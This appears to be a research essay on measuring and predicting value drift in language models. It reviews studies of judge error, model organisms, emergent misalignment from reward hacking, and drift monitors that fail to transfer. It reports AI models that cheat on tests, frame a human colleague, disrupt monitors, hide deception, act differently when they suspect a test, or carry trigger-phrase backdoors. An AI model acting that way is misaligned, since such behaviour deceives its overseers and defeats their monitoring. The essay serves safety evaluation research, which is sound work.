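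The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of human labels for several models depends on this assumption. The assumption is risky for drift because fine-tuning can change a model's style as well as its values, and the judge may assess the new style less accurately. The paper also considers PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on a sample of the model's answers and adjusts for how the judge's verdicts differ between that sample and the rest. In its simplest form, if people label 5% of the sample misaligned, and the judge labels 7% of the sample and 9% of the other answers misaligned, the estimate is 5% + (9% − 7%) = 7%. This method doesn't assume fixed error rates across models, but people have to label a new sample for each model.

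No formula helps much when the judge consistently misses some kind of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one batch it reported no failures at all. The paper concludes that a 0% result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. This is right when the judge misses every failure of a particular kind, as it may even if it catches a fifth of failures overall. The conclusion is a little too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known and applies equally to every failure. With a sensitivity of 20%, no positives in 1,000 independent cases would then imply a true rate below about 1.5%.

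### Working from confirmed cases alone

Some developers will have a few confirmed drift events and many unchecked records. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled data. The usual starting assumption is that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all the real ones. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) made this assumption explicit.

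If that holds, recall is easy to estimate. A predictor that flags 32 of 40 confirmed drift events has a recall of about 80%. The other scores depend on the base rate π among the unlabelled records. If the predictor flags a share u of those records and has recall r, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show that

false-alarm rate = (u − πr) / (1 − π)

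precision = πr / u

AUROC = (A − π/2) / (1 − π)

where A is the AUROC calculated as if every unlabelled record were quiet. For a predictor that flags 5% of the unlabelled records and has an A of 0.90, the results are:

| Base rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.900 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 16% | 0.904 |
| 4% | 1.9% | 64% | 0.917 |
| 6.25% | 0% | 100% | 0.927 |

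The base rate can't exceed 6.25%, because above that the predictor would have flagged more drifting records than it flagged in total. Below that ceiling, the data fit every row equally well. AUROC hardly changes across the rows, so treating unlabelled records as quiet barely distorts it when drift is rare, but precision could be almost anything.

Elkan and Noto show how to estimate the base rate as well. They train a classifier to distinguish labelled records from unlabelled ones. If every real case has the same chance c of being labelled, the classifier should output c for an unmistakable real case, so its average output over held-out labelled cases estimates c. If c is 0.2 and there are 40 confirmed events, there must be about 200 in all. In a simulation where c was 0.2, the method gave an estimate of 0.193.

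Two conditions make this hard to use for drift. The confirmed and unlabelled cases must come from the same pool. Elkan and Noto note that the base rate can't be identified if the two sets were collected separately, such as published examples of drift and a developer's own logs. Real cases must also be clearly distinguishable from others, which Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, consider unlikely in practice. If real cases and others overlap, the classifier's average output is too low and the estimated base rate is too high.

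The assumption of random labelling is also doubtful, because people tend to notice the most obvious drift. Bekker and Davis give the parallel of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors diagnose less often. If 30 of 100 drift events are blatant and 70 are subtle, a predictor that catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones has a true recall of 48%. But if staff have confirmed 60% of the blatant events and only 10% of the subtle ones, its recall on confirmed events will be about 73%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how the chance of confirmation varies, but developers will seldom know that. And if staff found the confirmed events by following up the predictor's own alarms, its recall on those events will be 100% no matter how many other events it missed.

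Some "confirmed" events may also be mistakes. If 10% of the 40 events were not drift and the base rate is 1%, Jain and colleagues' formula for noisy labels raises the recall from 80% to 88%, because the predictor correctly did not flag most of the mistaken events.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

Evaluators can sometimes estimate error rates without any confirmed cases by comparing several imperfect indicators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the right answer. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize. Such methods are called latent-class models because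 they treat the truth as an unobserved, or latent, category.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without labelled cases if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields four counts (both tests positive, only the first, only the second, neither). Since each population's total is fixed, only three of its counts are independent, which gives six independent numbers altogether. The unknowns also number six, with a miss rate and a false-positive rate for each test and a base rate for each population. Swapping "diseased" and "healthy" throughout fits the data equally well, so researchers must also assume that at least one test is better than chance.

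Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had also tested 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and found that the first test missed 3.0% of them and the second 3.3%.

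For drift, the two tests might be an activation monitor and a language-model judge, applied to runs on vetted data and to runs on data that customers upload. The method assumes that each indicator has the same error rates in both sets of runs. It also assumes that, given whether a checkpoint is really drifting, a mistake by one indicator makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. (Their own example used two skin tests, so the good agreement on missed cases was partly luck.)

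The method can fail completely when two indicators share a weakness. Suppose two judges are meant to detect drift but react to a harsh tone instead. Each fails to flag 5% of harsh checkpoints and flags 5% of polite ones. In each of two sets of 2,000 checkpoints, 10% are drifting, regardless of tone. Tone is harsh in 20% of the first set and 60% of the second. In the first set, both judges flag 365 checkpoints, exactly one judge flags 190 and neither flags 1,445. They agree more than 90% of the time, and the latent-class model fits the counts perfectly.

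| | Latent-class estimate | Truth in first set | Truth in second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge's miss rate | 5% | 77% | 41% |
| Each judge's false-alarm rate | 5% | 23% | 59% |
| Base rate | 20% and 60% | 10% | 10% |

The estimates are accurate for harsh tone, which both judges react to, but they don't measure drift. Adding checkpoints would only make the wrong answer more precise, and a third judge that also reacts to tone would seem to confirm it.

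Real indicators will rarely be this bad, and partial dependence is less harmful. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Researchers can build the dependence into the model, although *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says they should ideally specify it in advance, based on how the tests work. Two similarly trained language models reading the same answers are an obvious case for modelling this dependence.

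A small human audit is a better safeguard. It should include cases where the indicators agree, because shared errors can only be found there. In the example, the latent-class model estimates that about 99% of the 365 checkpoints flagged by both judges are drifting, but the true figure is 10%. Reviewing ten of them would almost certainly expose the mistake, provided the reviewers don't also react to tone.

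### When the label depends on beliefs or intentions

All these methods assume that each case has a true label that a careful enough reviewer could find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption often fails for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They think nobody yet has enough reliably labelled examples to test a detector of such deception.

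One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what they expect an opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A harder case is a model that was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalized if its summaries mentioned nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor or have acquired a habit. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changed as it would if the model were planning.

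Researchers often elicit lies by giving a model a fictional role, which also makes it harder to label the response as a real lie. In one scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model is a secret-service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and gaze, as in a short story. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most described them as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading, so the answers are only modest evidence that the models had treated the scenario as fiction when responding to it.

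A prompt may also change what the model believes. Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept to that identity even when told it could stop role-playing. It readily dropped the act when it had only been told to pretend to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain instruction had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false statement was not a lie. They think the contrast with the "pretend" version counts against the alternative explanation that Gemini was just obeying its instructions more firmly.

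Researchers could try to avoid these problems by looking for statements that a model knows to be false, without asking about intent. But they would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, which is often unambiguous when the model writes out a plan to deceive. But this would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write about it, so a detector that only recognized talk of deception would get a perfect score.

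Another option is to fine-tune a known belief into a model and then train it to say the opposite. But fine-tuning doesn't always implant the belief, and checking whether it has worked again requires finding out what the model believes, which is harder if the model has learned to hide it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in realistic tasks, where an agent's actions can contradict what it says, although such behaviour usually has many possible explanations. They also don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic ones, but they point out that nobody could show this without examples of strategic deception to test it on.

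They also suggest a way to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models could play a game that rewards lying, where only one of them can use the detector. If that model wins more often, the detector provides useful information. A developer could adapt this to drift by giving alarms to the teams responsible for a random half of training runs, then comparing how much drift reaches the released models in each half. Nobody would need to decide whether each alarm was correct, but the comparison would take many runs if drift is rare, and someone would still have to measure drift at the end.

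### How much of this applies to value drift

Much of the argument doesn't apply to value drift, because drift is a change in the values a model expresses in its behaviour. A model that starts giving dangerous medical advice has drifted, whether or not it planned to. Smith and colleagues themselves say that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and correct it without settling what the model intends. Role-play is also less of a problem, since researchers can give the model the same prompts before and after training. Olmo-3's increased willingness to comply with harmful role-play was worth predicting even if the model treated every scene as fiction.

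A change in a model's beliefs can look like a change in its values. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on documents claiming that a common drug is dangerous, and it stops recommending the drug. It may care about patients as much as before, but a test of its recommendations would show a change. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets us infer the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, but we are often unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. In simple cases, developers can ask factual questions alongside the value questions to see whether the model's beliefs have changed too.

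The argument applies fully when a model behaves the same on the tests but its dispositions have changed. Kaplan's model gave normal-looking answers with reasoning switched on and worse ones with it switched off. Smith and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. If a predictor raised an alarm about one of these models and nobody tried the phrase, the test would count the alarm as false. Smith and colleagues treat a belief or goal as whatever best predicts how a system would behave, including in situations that haven't arisen. The hidden change is therefore real and could in principle show up in a test, but no developer can try every situation.

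Labelling is even harder when the model can recognize a test. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, the judge and the human reviewers would both label it as showing no drift, and a larger audit would repeat the error. A predictor based on activations would be especially valuable here, but scoring it against behavioural labels would turn its correct alarms into false positives.

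Developers should therefore state which situations their labels cover, and report unresolved alarms separately from false ones. In the earlier invented example of 100 runs, 8 of the 26 alarms were correct and 18 seemed false. If further testing could rule out a hidden change in only 13 of those 18, the other 5 would be unresolved, and precision would be between 31% and 50%.

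## Whether deliberately induced drift resembles real drift

Researchers who induce drift avoid many of these labelling problems because they know what they trained into the model. But they have to show that the induced drift resembles unintended drift in the signals a predictor uses.

### The case for inducing drift

A researcher who fine-tunes a model on harmful medical advice knows which examples were harmful and the training step at which they first appeared. They can repeat the run with correct advice to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. They can also produce the hundreds of drift events needed for a tight bound on the miss rate, far more than any developer is likely to have confirmed in natural training.

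Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, chose model organisms for similar reasons. They point out that the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown, and that other changes are hard to rule out as its cause. They built 108 organisms, each with one of four known faults, and trained them further with seven methods that push a model to agree with itself. This training needs few labels, and developers tend to treat it as harmless. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but the seven methods reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse, a contrast that a handful of natural cases could not have revealed.

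A known cause of drift doesn't always produce it. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the first round of training failed to produce the intended fault. That made sense for their question, but a test of a drift predictor should keep such runs. The model was trained on harmful data but didn't drift, so these runs show whether a predictor forecasts drift or only detects bad data.

There is also some reason to expect induced and natural drift to look alike inside a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers under instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and Nadaf recorded how its activations differed. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared directions throughout a harmful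 fine-tuning run cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

If this structure exists before fine-tuning, other routes to misalignment may use it too, and a predictor that monitors it might work on drift from any source. This is a conjecture, because Nadaf tested only one model and only drift that was deliberately induced. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the result isolates broad misalignment less cleanly than it first appears to.

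Nadaf also found that the first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers, but that a first step on ordinary chat data did so slightly more, relative to the size of the step (a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019). A predictor of this kind that used only this measurement would therefore give false alarms during harmless training.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Too few natural drift events have been confirmed to test resemblance directly, which would require scoring one predictor on many induced events and many natural ones. Most of the evidence instead concerns auditing tools, which are meant to identify behaviour that someone planted in a finished model. This evidence applies to drift predictors only by analogy, because a predictor has to forecast whether behaviour will cross a threshold rather than identify behaviour that is already there.

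The analogy with auditing tools is closest for predictors that use activations. The trait-space monitor, like several auditing tools, starts from the difference in a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. If inducing a behaviour makes that difference unnaturally clear, the monitor and the auditing tools will probably score better than they would on behaviour that arose naturally. The analogy is much weaker for predictors that use only training data.

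### Traces that make detection too easy

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

The researchers ran each organism and its original through 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the organism's training. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), then interpreted the result in two ways. One method translates the difference into related words. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The other method magnifies the difference and adds it back while the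 organism answers an everyday request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same organism pitched high-growth stocks.

GPT-5, acting as an auditor, identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of organisms when it had these readings and asked the models five questions. Without the readings, it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Chat tuning, the broad training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, left almost no such trace. Minder and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a topic, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that topic on every input. When the researchers removed the trace from three fine-tuned models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

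When drift is induced by training models on narrow datasets, a predictor tested on those models may be detecting narrow training instead of drift. It would then raise false alarms on harmless narrow datasets and miss drift caused by broad ones. Including harmless narrow datasets as controls can reveal the false alarms, but finding the misses requires cases of drift from broad training.

Narrow fine-tuning is sometimes realistic, though. Businesses fine-tune models for a single kind of work, and a developer that monitors its customers' fine-tuning would see traces like these. Minder and colleagues could also still read the traces when they compared organisms with the base model, before chat tuning. A faulty narrow dataset near the end of a long training process might therefore be easy to spot.

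Their remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about a false fact greatly weakened the trace, and when the amounts were equal, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the topic. However, the model may then learn the planted behaviour less well, as happened most clearly with Llama 3.2 1B.

### Equal behaviour, unequal detection

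An organism may be easy to read just because it shows its planted behaviour very often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training so that, with few exceptions, organisms with the same planted behaviour showed it at similar rates. They used seven methods to train 61 organisms from two models of about 1 billion parameters, planting three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

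They also made 96 organisms by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of an organism that already has the quirk. Their main auditing tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It revealed the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained organisms but only 16.3% on distilled ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would have given about 29%, which is far from the rate for either kind. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms pick up the odd style of their training data, while a distilled model learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers.

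Integrated training was the most realistic of the seven methods. Because OLMo2-1B's training data is public, the researchers could repeat its DPO stage with the quirk worked into some of the examples. The resulting organisms were essentially always the hardest or second hardest to read with an activation oracle or with steering, which adds activation differences back while the model writes. This pattern did not hold for the Italian-food quirk under the logit lens, a simpler tool that converts activations directly into likely words. If natural drift resembles the integrated organisms, tests on the usual kind of organism overstate how visible natural drift is. But the models were small, the quirks were harmless, and the researchers altered only one stage of training.

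In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues using OLMo and activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because their unrelated data also weakened the planted behaviour, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally frequent with and without the extra data.

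Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many different ways, including distillation, and matching the organisms on how often they show the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, supports the advice about variety, because results on organisms trained on synthetic documents (invented articles and posts about the behaviour) often failed to carry over to organisms trained on example conversations. To compare lead times fairly, a test of drift predictors would also need to match runs on when they cross the threshold, since two runs can reach the same final rate of misaligned answers at different speeds.

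### Artefacts in the timing

Researchers know when they introduced the harmful data, but how soon behaviour changes can depend on details unrelated to values. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the original runs, just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and in one setup the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. However, the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. A lead time measured on the original runs would therefore have partly reflected answer length.

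Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights, which earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one about 200 steps into the first risky phase but none in the later phases, even though behaviour had changed abruptly at the start of the safe phase. A predictor that relied on this turn would have missed that second change.

### Damage that makes detection harder

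Narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports unnatural behaviour in existing model organisms, including less consistent preferences and poorer instruction-following. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 organisms to investigate whether such damage affects auditing tools. The organisms were based on Gemma 2 2B and had learned to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. They kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning.

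The researchers then retrained the organisms with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In these cases, damage to the organisms made the tool look worse than it would on a healthy model.

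The pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's gender, age or race, and audited 163 versions using the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Among race-biased versions, the lens revealed more about the planted bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but among gender-biased versions, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). All these results are correlations, so something else about the training may explain both the damage and the readings.

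To limit damage, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training a model to imitate example answers. They also recommend averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(organism)

When one age-biased organism was averaged with the original model, lowering the organism's share, q, from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent. Medical accuracy recovered from 82% to as much as 97% of the original's level as q fell, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too rare for the organism to be useful. Averaging could be an easy way to make models just above and just below a drift test's threshold. It can't help measure lead time, because the averaged models are not checkpoints from a real run.

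Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which made their organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. But their organisms had almost no readable trace before mixing, so there was little to remove. It therefore makes sense to check for a trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one.

Induced drift can thus bias a test in either direction. Readable traces make a tool look better than it is, and damage can make it look worse. Damage could also inflate a drift predictor's score if the predictor responds to a general loss of ability that happens to accompany misalignment. A developer can't correct for these biases by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because it is unknown whether the score is too high or too low.

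### From staged to natural drift

Cases closer to natural drift would reduce this uncertainty. Researchers can stage a case completely or leave much of it to training.

| Kind of case | What researchers arrange | What they leave to training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An instruction to show the behaviour | Nothing, since the weights stay the same |
| Narrowly fine-tuned | A dataset devoted to one topic or behaviour | Whether the behaviour spreads |
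| Integrated | Altered examples within an ordinary training stage | How the behaviour combines with everything else the stage teaches |
| Reinforcement learning with loopholes | Tasks that reward cheating, often with hints | Whether the model cheats, and whether other misbehaviour follows |
| Ordinary training | Only the usual goals of development | Whether any drift occurs |

A prompted organism hasn't drifted, because its behaviour lasts only as long as the instruction, but it can still help test whether a judge can detect that behaviour. Prompting is also less precise than training in the results Szablewski and colleagues report. Their prompted organisms showed their quirks in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated questions, compared with at most 1% for the trained organisms.

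*Three types of model organism* calls a model organism natural if researchers make a plausible change to training and observe the effects, and constructed if they optimize directly for the property they want to study. It appears to count emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning as natural. That is reasonable in a study of how misalignment spreads, since nobody trains the broad misbehaviour directly, but it is too broad for a test of drift predictors. Researchers choose the fine-tuning data expecting it to cause drift, while developers try to keep such data out.

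Narrow fine-tuning resembles natural drift somewhat more closely when the data is harmless. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. In the first case, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned, and in the second, 4.5%. These rates are similar to the 4.0% the paper cites for malicious code. But neither case would count as a drift event under the trait-space monitor's 6% threshold.

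### Misalignment that follows reward hacking

With reinforcement learning, researchers can induce misalignment without writing the misaligned answers themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the Anthropic team told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained them on coding tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that they sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

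Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only the synthetic documents to go on, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The misalignment that followed was inconsistent. These are the shares of misaligned responses in the four Olmo runs that used only the documents:

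| Run | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model can invent wrongdoing by a human colleague to gain influence. This test accounts for most of the high averages in the 7B runs. All four runs stay below 6% on the open-ended questions, so a drift test that relied on such questions and the 6% threshold would label every run quiet, including the one in which the model framed its colleague in 65% of trials.

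Some of the misalignment may also have come from the documents, which had already raised average misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. This did not happen in Anthropic's study. In most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested a hand-picked checkpoint from just after cheating peaked, so their results are little help in judging how early a predictor could have warned of misalignment.

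Another team used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without hints or synthetic documents. Both models discovered ways to cheat, and they also cheated more often on some new tasks. Yet on the six tests from Anthropic's study, misalignment stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on narrow harmful data. The fine-tuning therefore produced drift events on which a predictor could be tested, while the reinforcement learning produced almost none. The team acknowledges that its tasks were nearly all in software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have had broader effects.

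Jose and Stastny did find a clear rise in misalignment when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the available cheats in the prompt. The rise came as cheating became prevalent, and runs where the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The rate of cheating might therefore be a useful warning sign in this setting, but the other team's models cheated just as readily without becoming broadly misaligned.

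Jose and Stastny's main experiment gives reason to doubt any predictor that relies on what a model says about itself. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, which suggested that learning to cheat would no longer make it misaligned in other ways. But the four runs with the documents ended up more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them. The documents had caused some misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when they left that test out.

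These studies used different models, tasks and hints, so it is hard to say why only some of them found broad misalignment. Published results may also exaggerate how often it occurs if researchers who fail to produce it are less likely to publish.

### Whether these cases count as natural

None of these runs fully fits the definition of natural drift. Jose and Stastny made their tests wrong on purpose, Golechha and colleagues supplied descriptions of the cheats, and the team that gave no hints still chose tasks with loopholes. Anthropic used environments from real development, but it too told the models how to cheat.

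These experiments are close to ordinary training, however. Developers already train models on tasks with imperfect scoring, and Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's training data, or may have done so already. Researchers set up the opportunity to cheat, but they don't train the wider misalignment directly. The same tasks also left some models misaligned and others largely unchanged, so a predictor couldn't succeed just by recognizing harmful data. Forecasting which runs will become broadly misaligned would be much better evidence that a predictor can anticipate natural drift than telling harmful advice from correct advice.

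The most natural drift in these studies may have occurred in a control run. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 7B with the loopholes closed, to show what reinforcement learning does without cheating, and the model still moved slightly towards misalignment, which nobody had intended. One small shift is too little to score a predictor on, but researchers often run controls like this. If they kept the checkpoints and tested them as carefully as the main runs, they could gradually collect unintended changes, along with many runs that showed little or no change, for scoring predictors.

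## Whether a score on one kind of induced drift carries over to others

Nobody has enough confirmed cases of natural drift to test whether a predictor tuned on induced drift also works on natural drift. The nearest available substitute is to tune the predictor on some kinds of induced drift and test it on another, because natural drift will also differ from whatever the developer used for tuning. If a predictor tuned on drift caused by harmful medical advice misses drift caused by another harmful dataset, there is little reason to expect it to catch unintended drift.

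Passing a transfer test is weaker evidence than failing one. Researchers choose methods that cause drift in a short, cheap run, so all the kinds they test may share some feature that natural drift lacks. A predictor that relies on it would pass every transfer test and still miss natural drift. Researchers also test few kinds of drift, and five successes out of five would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on other kinds, even similar ones.

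### The trait-space monitor on new data

Nghiem and colleagues ran several transfer tests on their trait-space monitor, which estimates a model's rate of misaligned answers from its activations and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%. They refitted the monitor to the new conditions only in the recalibrated case.

| What differs from calibration | Fitted model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
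|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets (the main test) | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Datasets, with no harmful advice in calibration | Random forest | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.978 |
| Datasets, with no harmful advice or extreme sports in calibration | Random forest | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.674 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | Random forest | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Unseen model, Phi-4 14B | Random forest | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
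| Unseen model, Qwen 14B | Random forest | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.832 |
| Unseen model, Qwen 14B | Ridge regression | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.936 |
| Datasets, after recalibration on Qwen 14B | Random forest | 16.4% | 0.0% | 0.930 |

The main test used new datasets, but two of the three contained harmful advice, as did one of the four calibration datasets. For a stricter test, the researchers removed all harmful advice from calibration and tested the monitor on the three harmful-advice datasets. It missed 24 of 316 dangerous checkpoints. Thirteen of those misses were Qwen checkpoints, and the miss rate for Qwen was 32%.

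Also removing a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports raised the average miss rate to 68.0%. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but only 1.9% of Mistral's.

The cause lies partly in the fitted model. Without the sports data, calibration included 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest averages rates from the calibration data, so it can't predict a rate higher than any it was fitted on. It therefore could not raise an alarm for Qwen or Gemma. The result is weak evidence about whether the seven traits respond to harmful advice, but a developer whose calibration runs never drifted would have an equally useless alarm.

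A failure on Mistral is harder to explain this way. School mathematics was meant to be a harmless control, but 9 of Mistral's 39 checkpoints on it exceeded 6% misaligned answers. The monitor missed all nine when the researchers calibrated it on the other three datasets, even though training Mistral on the code and harmful-compliance data had produced plenty of dangerous checkpoints. These nine are the closest the study comes to natural drift, since nobody chose the mathematics problems to cause misalignment. The evidence is still thin, because the nine checkpoints come from at most three runs and some may have crossed the threshold by chance.

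### New training methods and new models

When Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA-calibrated monitor to 36 fully fine-tuned runs, it missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints. Of the missed checkpoints, 23 came from Llama fine-tuned on the number sequences, a dataset that had caused no drift events under LoRA.

The monitor still ranked the checkpoints well (AUROC 0.931), but its estimates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5%, without changing the definition of danger, would have cut the miss rate to 8.9% and raised the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. The researchers found this threshold using the test labels, so it explains the failure but doesn't show that a developer could have avoided it.

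Transfer to larger models varied widely. A monitor calibrated on the four original models caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints from Phi-4 14B. On Qwen 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, and ridge regression missed 19. Ridge regression had been the worst of the three fitted models in the main test, so a developer using that test to choose between the two would have picked the random forest.

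Recalibrating the random forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced its misses from 55 to 9. Recalibration is therefore practical when a developer adopts a new model and has the resources to induce drift in it. However, it requires labelled examples of the kind of drift being predicted, so it does not help with natural drift, for which the developer has none.

In most of these tests, the ranking held up better than the alarm threshold. A change of conditions may therefore matter less to a team that investigates a fixed number of the highest-scoring checkpoints than to one that investigates only when an estimate exceeds 6%. But the ranking can fail too, as the AUROC of 0.674 without the sports data suggests. That figure may overstate the problem because it is based on comparing scores from monitors fitted separately to four models.

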